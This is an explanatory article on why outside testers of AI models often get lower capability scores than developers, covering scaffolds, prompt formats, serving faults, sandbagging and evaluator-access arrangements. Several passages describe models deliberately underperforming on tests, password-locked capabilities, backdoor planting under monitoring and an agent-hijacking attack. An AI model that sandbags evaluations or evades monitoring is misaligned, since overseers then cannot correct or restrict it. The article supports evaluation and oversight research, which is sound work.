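# Information asymmetry between AI developers and external testers in eliciting model capabilities

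## Capability elicitation and the two gaps in a test result

Information asymmetry between AI developers and external testers is a difference in what the two sides know about getting the best performance out of an AI model. The developer has usually tried many combinations of instructions, tools and settings and knows which of them work, while an outside tester usually does not know the developer's best combination. Since a test score depends on these choices, two competent teams can give one model the same tasks and get very different scores. This is a minor problem in a product comparison but a serious one when governments act on the score, for instance to decide whether a state has kept a promise not to release models above a certain level of danger.

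The tests at issue are capability evaluations. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes an evaluation as a set of tasks that a tester presents to a model, and a capability evaluation as one that aims to measure what the model can do in a certain area. (The Network consists of nine countries and the European Union, and works on shared testing methods.) Testers use a separate term, propensity, for how a model is likely to behave.

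Testers can rarely have a model perform the dangerous act itself, so they use a substitute task. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* breaks the procedure into four steps: choose a measure of risk, build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it, get the best possible performance on the proxy, and extrapolate from that performance to the risk. In one example, the measure of risk is the number of backdoors, hidden flaws that let an intruder into a program, that a model would plant in a company's code. The proxy is a set of programming problems in which the model tries to plant a backdoor despite monitoring, while a team prompts it to attack as well as it can. A statistical estimate then extrapolates the result to real use. The asymmetry between developer and tester arises in the third step, getting the best performance on the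 proxy.

### One model under two setups

As a harmless example, suppose two testers want to know whether a chatbot can talk someone through opening an old filing cabinet whose key is missing. The first types the question in a single line, the model replies that it cannot help with picking locks, and the tester records a failure. The second obtains a version of the model that does not refuse such requests, tells it the make of the lock, lets it search the manufacturer's manuals, and asks for one step at a time. She also writes a small program that records the result of each step and returns the record to the model before it proposes the next. She allows thirty steps where the first tester allowed one answer, and the cabinet opens.

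The second tester was doing capability elicitation, which means getting a trained model to show what it can do through prompting, tools, settings or fine-tuning (a short round of further training, here perhaps on a few hundred solved locksmith's cases). Her elicitation setup is everything another person would need to reproduce her result with that model: the prompts and their format, the tools, the scaffold, the settings, the budget of steps or computing time, and any fine-tuning. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software around the model that lets it act in steps, use tools and manage its context (the text available to it at any moment). The version that answered her is a helpful-only model, which has not had the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

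Other techniques need more computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, lists generating several answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another's work. The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and reports that current methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. This makes a good setup for a particular model valuable, since a tester cannot simply look it up.

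Small choices in the scaffold can greatly affect a model's score. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a benchmark of simple two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Its official scaffold was deliberately generic. It discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at every turn from a list of moves and some brief notes. The scaffold in OpenAI's own products keeps the reasoning and summarises long histories. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that switching on these two settings roughly tripled the score of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in high scores and ran this comparison itself, but the mechanism is easy to follow, and the benchmark's operator has since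 seen a large effect of the same kind in its own tests of a later model.

That operator, ARC Prize, now reports results from both kinds of scaffold in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* because they answer different questions. A minimal scaffold, the same for every company's model, shows how models compare. A scaffold with features that a provider designed for its own model shows how well that model can do. An inspector who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous needs the second kind of result, so testing every model the same way is a poor rule for that purpose. The International Network likewise notes that a tester who uses a prompt poorly suited to a model learns little about what the model could do with a better one.

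The Network's list of settings that affect a score also includes how much a model may reason before answering, how many attempts it gets, and how a company runs it. Nominally the same model may have different abilities at two providers because one uses a compressed copy or allows less context. *Frontier Lag (2026)*, an audit of how academic papers report such results, says that a capability claim "is really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it leaves out how the tester elicited the capability.

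### What a missed capability does to an agreement

Under-elicitation occurs when a weak setup produces a test result below what the model could do. It is dangerous because of how regulators and companies use test results. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual process, in which evaluators assess how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, this leads to some action, such as withholding the release. If it fails, everyone implicitly assumes that it lacks the dangerous capability. When poor elicitation caused the failure, the result is a false negative.

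A pass is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. If a model solves the tasks under a clumsy setup, it can solve them, unless it found the answers online or exploited a flaw in the test, which testers have to check. If it fails, it might still succeed under a better setup. Suppose an agreement restricts any model that solves half of a set of cyberattack tasks. An inspector with a weak setup might find a capable model below the threshold. The model would then go on general release, and anyone with a better scaffold would have the capability that the agreement was meant to contain. Developers acknowledge this problem in their own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* quotes one developer's commitment to use elicitation to "avoid underestimating model capabilities", but finds no justification that the developer's methods would match the efforts of real attackers.

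The developer trains the model. A tester is anyone else who measures it, such as a research group, a contractor or a government institute. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations (2026)* identifies three dimensions along which the developer's help to a tester varies: access to the model, information about it, and time. An inspectorate tests models on behalf of the parties to an agreement, and the inspected party is the state or developer whose model it tests.

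No international inspectorate for AI exists. In July, the opinion article *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) observed that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, while the British and American institutes test models under voluntary agreements with the developers. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to begin discussions on a framework that would include independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This was a political appeal, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte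 der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. With a General Assembly plenary on AI due on 15 December, the division of responsibilities and the power to enforce rules were still unsettled, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* noted. Any assessment of how an inspectorate would fare therefore has to draw on company testing, the national institutes and regional rules such as the EU's.

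### The disclosure gap and the unknown gap

Fix one model, one set of tasks and one date. Let T be the tester's result. Let K be the developer's best known result, the one it obtained with its strongest known setup, meaning the setup that gave the developer its best result on a stated kind of task by a stated date. Let B be the result that the best possible setup would produce, whether or not anyone has found that setup. Then:

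- disclosure gap = K − T
- unknown gap = B − K
- total shortfall of the test = B − T = (K − T) + (B − K)

The table uses invented numbers for a model that attempts 100 tasks. It shows the verdict under two possible agreements, one that restricts any model solving at least 50 tasks and one that restricts any model solving at least 60.

| | Tasks solved | Limit of 50 | Limit of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
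| Tester's result (T) | 31 | passes | passes |
| Developer's best known result (K) | 54 | restricted | passes |
| Best possible result (B) | 68 | restricted | restricted |

The disclosure gap is 23 tasks and the unknown gap is 14. If the limit is 50, the inspectorate's own setup clears a model that the developer knows exceeds it. A duty to hand over the strongest known setup corrects this, because the inspectorate can then reproduce the 54. If the limit is 60, the same duty raises the score, but the inspectorate still wrongly clears the model. The duty can raise T to K at most, because the developer cannot disclose a setup it does not have. The inspectorate may improve the developer's setup and reach, say, 58. The disclosed setup is a good starting point, but those four extra tasks come from the inspectorate's own work.

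B is also impossible to measure. Testing can show only that it is at least as high as the highest genuine score so far. An agreement can allow for the unknown gap by setting its limit some way below the level the parties fear and by repeating tests as methods improve, but it cannot require anyone to close the gap. The developer, by contrast, has K or could produce it, and K can change. If the developer finds a better scaffold and its best result rises from 54 to 60, six tasks move from the unknown gap to the disclosure gap and stay there until the developer hands over the new scaffold.

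The size of B depends on which threat the parties are worried about. Redwood Research distinguishes what a human adversary could get out of a model from what the model might do by itself once in use. For human adversaries, a developer can compare its testers with the likely attackers. A hundred full-time contractors probably outclass the lone terrorists they stand in for, but not the whole community of people who would tinker with a freely available model. Barnett and Thiergart likewise think that testers may be able to justify a claim of adequate elicitation for misuse, perhaps only if they have fine-tuning and models without safety training while the public has neither. For harm that a model causes autonomously, there is no human attacker to compare with, so testers would have to come close to the model's true limit. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way at present to show that anyone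 has done this. In the table's terms, an unknown gap of 14 tasks might be harmless if no plausible attacker could reach 68, but would matter fully if the model could reach 68 unaided.

Both gaps are meaningful only if the scores are valid. A developer that repeatedly adjusts its prompts on the tasks it reports will get a K that is too high, since the prompts will fit those tasks and not others like them. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation and recommends tuning on one part of the tasks and reporting results on another. An inspectorate needs a stricter version, in which K and T should both come from held-out tasks that neither the developer nor the model has seen and that nobody used to tune the setup.

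### Three causes of a low score

A tester who gets 31 cannot tell from the number alone why it is low. The developer may be concealing a setup that reaches 54, either to get a model past a threshold or to protect a commercial secret. But a disclosure gap does not prove concealment. OpenAI offered both ARC-AGI-3 settings in its public API, and said it was at first "puzzled" by its model's low scores. The testers had chosen a neutral scaffold for their own reasons. A faulty or compressed copy of the model could also lower T below K without the developer hiding anything.

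Alternatively, the developer may not know a better setup either. It hands over everything, the inspectorate reproduces the 54, and nobody can reach the 68 until somebody invents the right scaffold. Legal pressure on the developer does not help in this case, but more time, more skilled testers and repeated testing might.

A model may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform in a test, and the developer may be as unaware of this as the inspectorate. Sandbagging differs from refusal, which is usually visible in the transcript and which a helpful-only model mostly avoids. Redwood Research also distinguishes it from less strategic underperformance, such as a leftover aversion to harmful tasks or a habit of imitating what a human would do where some inhuman method would work better. The standard remedy is to fine-tune the model on tasks like those in the test, so that training penalises poor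 effort. Redwood gives a simple example of how this could fail. With five dangerous tasks for training and five for testing, a model might hold back only on collusion with other models, and collusion might happen to be among the test tasks, so training would never correct the behaviour.

Sandbagging can contribute to either gap. If the model underperforms for both the developer and the inspectorate, the lost performance is part of the unknown gap. If it recognises the inspectorate's tasks as a test and underperforms only there, the loss looks like a disclosure gap, and an inspectorate might accuse an honest developer of concealment. If the developer has found a round of fine-tuning that removes the sandbagging, that fine-tuning is part of its setup, and a duty to disclose would cover it.

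Information asymmetry exists only when the developer has a better setup than the tester, whether because the developer concealed it or because nobody passed it on. If an inspectorate uses the developer's strongest known setup and still finds a low score, it can stop suspecting the developer of withholding a better one, provided it can verify that the setup was the strongest. It still cannot conclude that the model is safe, because disclosure does not rule out ignorance or sandbagging.

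## What a developer knows about getting the best from its model

An outside tester could rediscover parts of a developer's strongest known setup in a few days, but can't obtain others unless the developer supplies them. Some of what makes a setup work is unwritten and known only to the people who built it.

### Message formats and trained-in tools

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers showing where each message begins and who wrote it. The developer trains the model on one arrangement of these markers and usually on particular tools, each with its own name and call format. If a tester uses another arrangement, the model still answers, so the tester may not notice the mismatch. But the model calls tools less reliably, and small errors can build up over a long task.

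In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It had trained both on its own chat format, harmony. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls correct use of this format "critical" to the models' best performance and reports that the larger model solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software faults. The same model scored 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard, which used a generic open-source scaffold.

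*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reports that by March 2026 no outsider had reproduced OpenAI's scores for the smaller model with tools, because OpenAI had disclosed neither the tools nor the scaffold. Mavrin started with the leaderboard's logs, in which the larger model had called apply_patch, a file-editing tool, 860 times although the scaffold didn't offer it. He thought this was a habit from training, and when he supplied the tool, the errors stopped. He then ran the smaller model with no tools defined and recorded which ones it tried to use. When he asked the model directly, it listed more than 170 tool names, most of them invented, so he kept only the few that it also called in practice.

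The official documentation put the tool definitions in the developer message, but the model called the tools reliably only after Mavrin moved them to the system message, whose instructions rank higher. Finally, he wrote a scaffold that sent messages directly in the harmony format, whereas other software first converts them from a common format. The smaller model then solved 60.4% of the tasks, compared with 60.7% in OpenAI's model card.

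Mavrin changed the tools and the format together, so his result does not show how much each contributed. At the highest reasoning setting he also reran attempts that had overflowed the model's memory, which may have raised the score slightly, but the medium setting matched as well (53.3% against 53.2%). He attributes the larger model's 36-point gap to the same mismatch but did not test his fix on that model.

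His probing took only about two thousand short queries. The more demanding requirements were a specialist's time and the idea of what to look for. He could also run the weights himself and read other people's logs. A tester who reaches a closed model through the company's servers normally avoids the conversion problem, because the company handles the format, but still has to guess at the tools. When the American and British institutes tested a version of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, the model had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. In their report, published by the American standards agency NIST, they warned that a version better optimised for tools might score higher on many of the tests.

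### System prompts

The system prompt is the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (2026), a benchmark of tasks with geographic and environmental data, measured the effect of changing only this prompt. Switching from one version of the prompt to the next raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 from 25.8% to 48.4% and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30.1% to 41.9%. These were single runs, but both gains were larger than any gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

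The developer knows more about prompting its model because it has tried more prompts and because it decided in training which instructions take precedence over others. A competent tester can still find a good prompt alone, by hand or with another language model proposing variants, but the search uses up test tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20 to 30% for the reported result. An inspectorate with 100 secret tasks would then report on about 25, and a score of 50% on 25 tasks has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. A good prompt from the developer would therefore leave more tasks for the reported result and save time.

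### Reasoning effort, sampling and budget

Many models accept a setting for how long to reason before answering. On SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b solved 47.9% of tasks at low effort, 52.6% at medium and 62.4% at high. But on a set of hard health questions, the smaller gpt-oss model's score fell from 12.9 at medium effort to 10.8 at high. Sampling settings control how random the model's choice of words is. The International Network warns that answers vary even when a tester sets the randomness to zero, so it recommends several trials per task.

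A tester sets a token budget, which limits how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) the model can use. OpenAI cites a British test on simulated computer networks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A tester can find this out without inside information, but needs roughly ten times the money. The developer has the whole curve, so it knows the budget beyond which more tokens add little. Without that curve, a tester with a fixed budget may stop too early and mistake the model's score at that point for its limit.

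### Serving configuration

In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b through eleven hosting providers on a mathematics competition, 32 times each. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports the results. Six providers scored 93.3%, Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0%, and a provider selling heavily compressed models scored 36.7%. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure's older software had ignored the reasoning-effort setting and run every request at medium. OpenAI's model card gives 80.0% for that competition at medium effort without tools, so anyone who had compared the two numbers could have guessed the fault. Microsoft fixed it, and within days Azure scored 93.3%.

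This also affects tests of dangerous skills. Durner found that gpt-oss-20b's scores on security evaluations sometimes differed by ten points or more between two combinations of graphics processor and serving software.

The International Network calls this degraded serving and lists four causes: heavy compression of the weights, bugs in the serving software, misconfigured chat formats, and changes on the host's side. It advises testers to run a small exploratory set of tasks first, check that the results broadly match the developer's reported scores, and investigate large discrepancies.

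This is sensible advice, but the check is weak with only the two to five tasks the document suggests. If the tasks are equally hard and a properly served copy of the model solves 93% of them, a copy degraded to 80%, like Azure's, would still solve five out of five about one time in three (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). The check also depends on the developer reporting its best score. If the developer has concealed a stronger setup and reported a modest score, a badly served model can match that score and falsely reassure the tester.

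Developers can make the check much stronger with little effort. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* provides a script that tests whether a host handles tool calls correctly, with a pass mark of no invalid requests and over 90% success. It also provides the test software that OpenAI used to verify one widely used serving program. An inspectorate would need such tools most if it insisted on running the weights on neutral machines, because it would gain independence from the developer but have to rebuild a serving system that the developer has already debugged.

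### Scaffold and context management

The Network's guidance helps less here because it leaves out agentic evaluations, in which a model works through a long task with tools, and refers readers to other documents for scaffold design. Agentic evaluations are the kind of test that matters most for cyberattack. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to give agentic capabilities particular attention next.

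Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran one model twice on 169 software tasks, changing only the scaffold's settings. In one run the model saw the full history in order. In the other, the scaffold shortened old tool results as space ran out and intervened when the work stalled. These changes raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72, and they helped three other models without retuning. The available context was very small (20,480 tokens), so the gain is probably lower for a model with ample context. A good engineer outside the company could also find this kind of improvement unaided.

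Other details depend on how the developer trained the model. A host that runs gpt-oss has to return the model's private reasoning to it between tool calls until it gives a final answer, then remove that reasoning from later turns. Keeping all the reasoning or discarding all of it is wrong, and the right rule is hard to guess without OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI says that condensing long histories, one of the two settings it switched on for ARC-AGI-3, also helps GPT-5.5 on simulated networks.

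The developer's product is not always the best scaffold for its model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on one benchmark with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. But in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, found no advantage for Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex over its own simple scaffolds. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared three popular scaffolds with a minimal one, using four models. None of the three raised any model's first-attempt score, and the score was clearly lower in five of the twelve comparisons.

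These results weaken the case for expecting a large secret advantage in every scaffold, but they cover only publicly available software, not what developers use internally for their own dangerous-capability tests. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) also found that a scaffold that helps one model can hurt another, and popular scaffolds release more than two versions a day. An inspector therefore learns little from a scaffold's name without also knowing its version and the model it was tuned for.

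### Repeated attempts

An attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. Testers model this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and one attempt does not affect another, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in twelve attempts. The gain from repeated attempts depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest scores 10% however many attempts it gets. For gpt-oss, OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each hacking exercise and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds.

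Running more attempts takes only money. Choosing the best one is trivial when the tester can verify success automatically, as in a hacking exercise where the model must find a secret code. In biology, no program can confirm that a laboratory plan would work, so a person or a tool has to pick the best answer. A developer that has built a good selector has an advantage there that a tester would struggle to match.

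Developers vary in how much of this they do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found repeated attempts in the published evaluations of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for models from 2025. It found no mention of any elicitation method for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. These companies may have done more than they published. If they did not, a duty to disclose would produce little information from them.

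### Models without safeguards, and further training

A tester cannot make a helpful-only version of a closed model. OpenAI made its version of gpt-oss with an additional stage of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, which requires access to the model's weights. Many companies also run classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests or answers, and only the company can switch them off. For its own tests, the developer already has a helpful-only version and can run it without the classifiers. Sharing this access with testers would take little effort, though the developer has reason to worry about where it might end up.

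When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with rival open models on biology, it was an outside tester of the rivals. It gave its own models web browsing and evaluated versions with extra training. It ran the rivals without browsing or fine-tuning and relied on prompts to get past their refusals. OpenAI thus applied weaker elicitation to other companies' models than to its own, even though it had ample resources and the rivals' weights were public.

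Fine-tuning can reach capabilities that prompts miss. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), researchers trained models to show certain abilities only in response to a password, then tried to recover the abilities without it, and fine-tuning worked best. Fine-tuning for dangerous skills requires suitable examples or reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice settings that score each attempt so training can reward success. OpenAI trained one version of gpt-oss on biology data from human experts and another on hacking exercises, using the internal training system behind its reasoning models. An inspectorate could gather data and build exercises, at considerable expense. Matching the training system would take a specialist team many months, and to test a closed model the inspectorate would still need access to the weights or a service that fine-tunes them on request.

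Even so, OpenAI described its hacking results as likely lower bounds, since better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially. Outsiders also improved its work. OpenAI showed METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang non-public details of the data, methods and scaffolds, and answered their questions for an hour. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including a test of stronger scaffolds.

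### The log, and what only staff know

A developer's internal evaluations leave a record of what its staff tried, what failed and where the model is weak. This may be the most useful document for a tester, because it narrows the search for a good setup to a few candidates. A setup with six parts and four plausible options for each has 4,096 possible combinations, and a tester cannot safely choose the parts one at a time because they interact. The record also helps testers spot suspicious low scores, such as those on tasks that the model used to refuse or often answered in the wrong format.

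Outsiders cannot reconstruct such a log, and its value depends on how well the staff kept it. The International Network asks testers to record every setting they tried or discarded, with reasons, along with the model version, the host and the exact version of the code. The AI Security Institute has its researchers report negative results too, so that colleagues do not repeat failed experiments. Developers that kept records to this standard would have a log fit to share with external testers. *Expanding External Access* treats full internal evaluation reports, together with transcripts of attempts to break the model's safeguards, as the most comprehensive level of disclosure about internal testing. This material is correspondingly sensitive.

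Developers don't log everything they learn about their models. In the GeoNatureAgent tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 30.1% although its partial-credit score was 85%. The testers suspected a mismatch in the format of its tool calls and flagged the result for checking. Someone who has read hundreds of the model's transcripts might recognise such a fault at once, and might also know how long to keep adjusting a prompt before giving up. The AI Security Institute treats the more intuitive side of elicitation as evolving norms among its staff and leaves it to a working group. An inspectorate can get this know-how only from people, by questioning the developer's engineers, working beside them or hiring some of them. Testers who examine several companies' models also build it up, which helps an inspectorate but worries the companies.

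In the table, italics mark the know-how that staff usually carry in their heads.

| Part of the setup | Who knows it | Can the developer write it down? | Does it need the developer's machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message format and trained-in tools | Developer; outsiders can infer some of it by probing | Yes, completely | No |
| System prompts | Both, but the developer has tried more | Yes; *which wording to try on a new kind of task* | No |
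| Reasoning effort, sampling, token budget | Both, if the tester can pay for the runs | Yes | No, but large budgets need much computing power |
| Serving configuration | Developer | Yes, with reference scores; *how to trace an odd result to its cause* | Usually for closed models, not for open weights |
| Scaffold and context management | Both; public scaffolds are sometimes as good | Yes, as code with a version number; *why each piece is there* | Rarely |
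| Repeated attempts and selection | Both; the developer may have a better selector | Yes | Only if the selector is an internal model |
| Helpful-only version, disabled classifiers | Developer alone, for closed models | No; the tester needs the model itself or a switch | Yes, unless the weights leave the company |
| Fine-tuning data and reinforcement-learning environments | Developer and its specialist contractors | Yes for data and environments; *how to run the training well* | Usually |
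| Log of internal evaluations | Developer alone | Yes, if staff kept one; *failures that nobody recorded* | No, though the developer may refuse to let it off the premises |

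## What outside testers receive now, and what rules entitle them to

Outside testers usually receive the model and have to work out the rest of the setup themselves. OpenAI describes its work with independent laboratories as open-ended testing in which "outside teams apply their own methods". During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outsiders much more access, and the European Commission gained the power to compel access. But the EU's rules do not mention a developer's strongest known setup, so anyone who wants it has to argue that broader wording covers it.

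### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, grades what a company gives its testers by model access, information and time. A tester with black-box access can only send the model queries and read its answers. Grey-box access might also let the tester fine-tune the model on their own data or see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access also lets the tester see and change the model's internal states. The paper defines three overall levels, each including everything in the one before.

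| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, including helpful-only versions and switched-off classifiers | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and control of sampling | White-box |
| Elicitation techniques | Assertions about internal tests and the techniques used | Detailed description of the test methods | Full internal reports and transcripts |
| Settings and scaffold | System prompt, and what the model is able and allowed to do | Sampling settings, non-public tool configurations | Architecture of the scaffold |
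| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Testers get information about elicitation techniques even at the lowest level, but only as assertions, which can be as brief as a yes or no. A tester at AL1 might learn that the developer fine-tuned the model for a hacking test, but would not receive the fine-tuned version or the data. Testers learn the scaffold's architecture only at AL3, and the paper lists it under deployment configurations, which concern the product as customers use it. If the developer built a different scaffold for its internal tests of dangerous capabilities, a tester would learn about it only from the full internal reports, if at all.

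No access level lists a working copy of the developer's elicitation setup as a separate item. An agreement that only required AL3 access would give testers the model's internals, which developers guard closely, yet the two sides could still dispute whether it covered a few files of scaffold code. Charnock and colleagues note that richer information can partly make up for a short test. This seems especially true of a scaffold, which testers can copy in minutes but might need weeks to rediscover.

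The paper describes AL2 as clearly within reach of today's companies. It had to rely on public information, so some private arrangements may already go further than the levels suggest.

### Tests before release

Time has been the most obvious shortage. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. They know of no company that has allowed more than 20 business days, the period the EU's Code of Practice gives as suitable for most tests. Citing METR, they add that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build their own scaffolds or repeat failed runs. A tester with a week can look for a good setup or run the tests properly, but will struggle to do both.

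OpenAI wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors of its model o3 received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates. With an early checkpoint, testers can debug their software before the final model arrives, but prompts tuned on the checkpoint may not suit the final version.

When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI gave it an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results. Such an attestation reveals no secrets and is almost no burden on the developer, and it puts the company on record, which may deter an outright lie. How much a tester can learn from it about the disclosure gap depends on what the tester claimed. In the earlier invented example, the tester gets the model to solve 31 tasks and the developer gets it to solve 54. The developer could truthfully attest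 that nothing contradicts a finding that the model can solve at least 31 tasks, but not a finding that it can solve no more than about 31. A tester who wants to learn about the gap should therefore ask whether the developer has ever obtained a higher score on comparable tasks, and even then has to take the answer on trust.

Government testers have had similar help under voluntary agreements. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Early access helped the CAISI team understand the system's architecture, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) recounts. The team found two vulnerabilities and at first thought attackers could not use them. On further analysis it combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half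 the time. A tester with less time might have reported the harmless first finding. (The aim here was to break into the product, not to measure the model's skills, but under-elicitation works the same way.)

Some testers also get models with weaker safeguards. OpenAI (2026) wrote in August 2026 that certain outside cyber evaluations use custom configurations with lowered safeguards to measure the underlying capability. The post was prompted by two of its testing partners finding incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the boundaries of the test. So a developer may have a safety reason to hesitate before handing over a strong setup, apart from its commercial interest in secrecy. An inspectorate that receives a stronger setup also needs a more secure sandbox.

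METR has seen more non-public material than most testers, although much of it concerned risk in general. For its review of a risk report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, METR (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read the models' private reasoning. Each company then decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose. Despite having had such access, METR (2026) concluded that a later Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised in particular the sample size and framing of a survey about model use.

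All this access depends on the companies' goodwill. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but the companies supply the access and the tokens. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls the relationship a "lopsided power dynamic". An evaluator that publicly complains about a poor setup risks being given a worse one next time.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside his company with the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The two companies have carried out their promises rather differently.

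Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an outside evaluator, and pays it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two firms already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had moved into its offices. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, they have desks, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic does not give them access to customer data, communications with lawyers or the architecture of its models. It worries that architectural details could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies,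 though it says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it.

The reported exclusions do not include prompts, scaffolds or logs of internal tests. If METR's team really has the same tools as the risk assessors, it can probably see the assessors' setups, and it can ask the people who built them why they work. This is the closest any known outside tester has come to a developer's full know-how. METR may also publish without Anthropic's approval. The company can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far.

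METR is so far the only tester at this level. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but can publish without permission. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. This arrangement is awkward for capability testing because an outside biology specialist may be better placed than a generalist to notice that a test has missed a biological capability, but receives less of the information that would explain a low score.

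OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to OpenAI, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include checkpoints, source code, evaluation data, documentation and conversations with engineers. A capability tester would want much the same access, but the projects mainly examine whether models work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch models that do. METR can run its own elicitation experiments, but only within a single large reinforcement-learning run.

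Apollo's project will last four months and Transluce's first will last six weeks. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that OpenAI may restrict what Apollo sees for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise because the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain people. That criticism looks fair if the standard is an employee's access. OpenAI presents the projects as a first phase, so access may widen.

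Under its publication terms, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees, including unwritten know-how, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Suppose an engineer mentioned that another scaffold did far better on the same tasks, and OpenAI declined to confirm it. Apollo would have to obtain that scaffold and reproduce the result, or else report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

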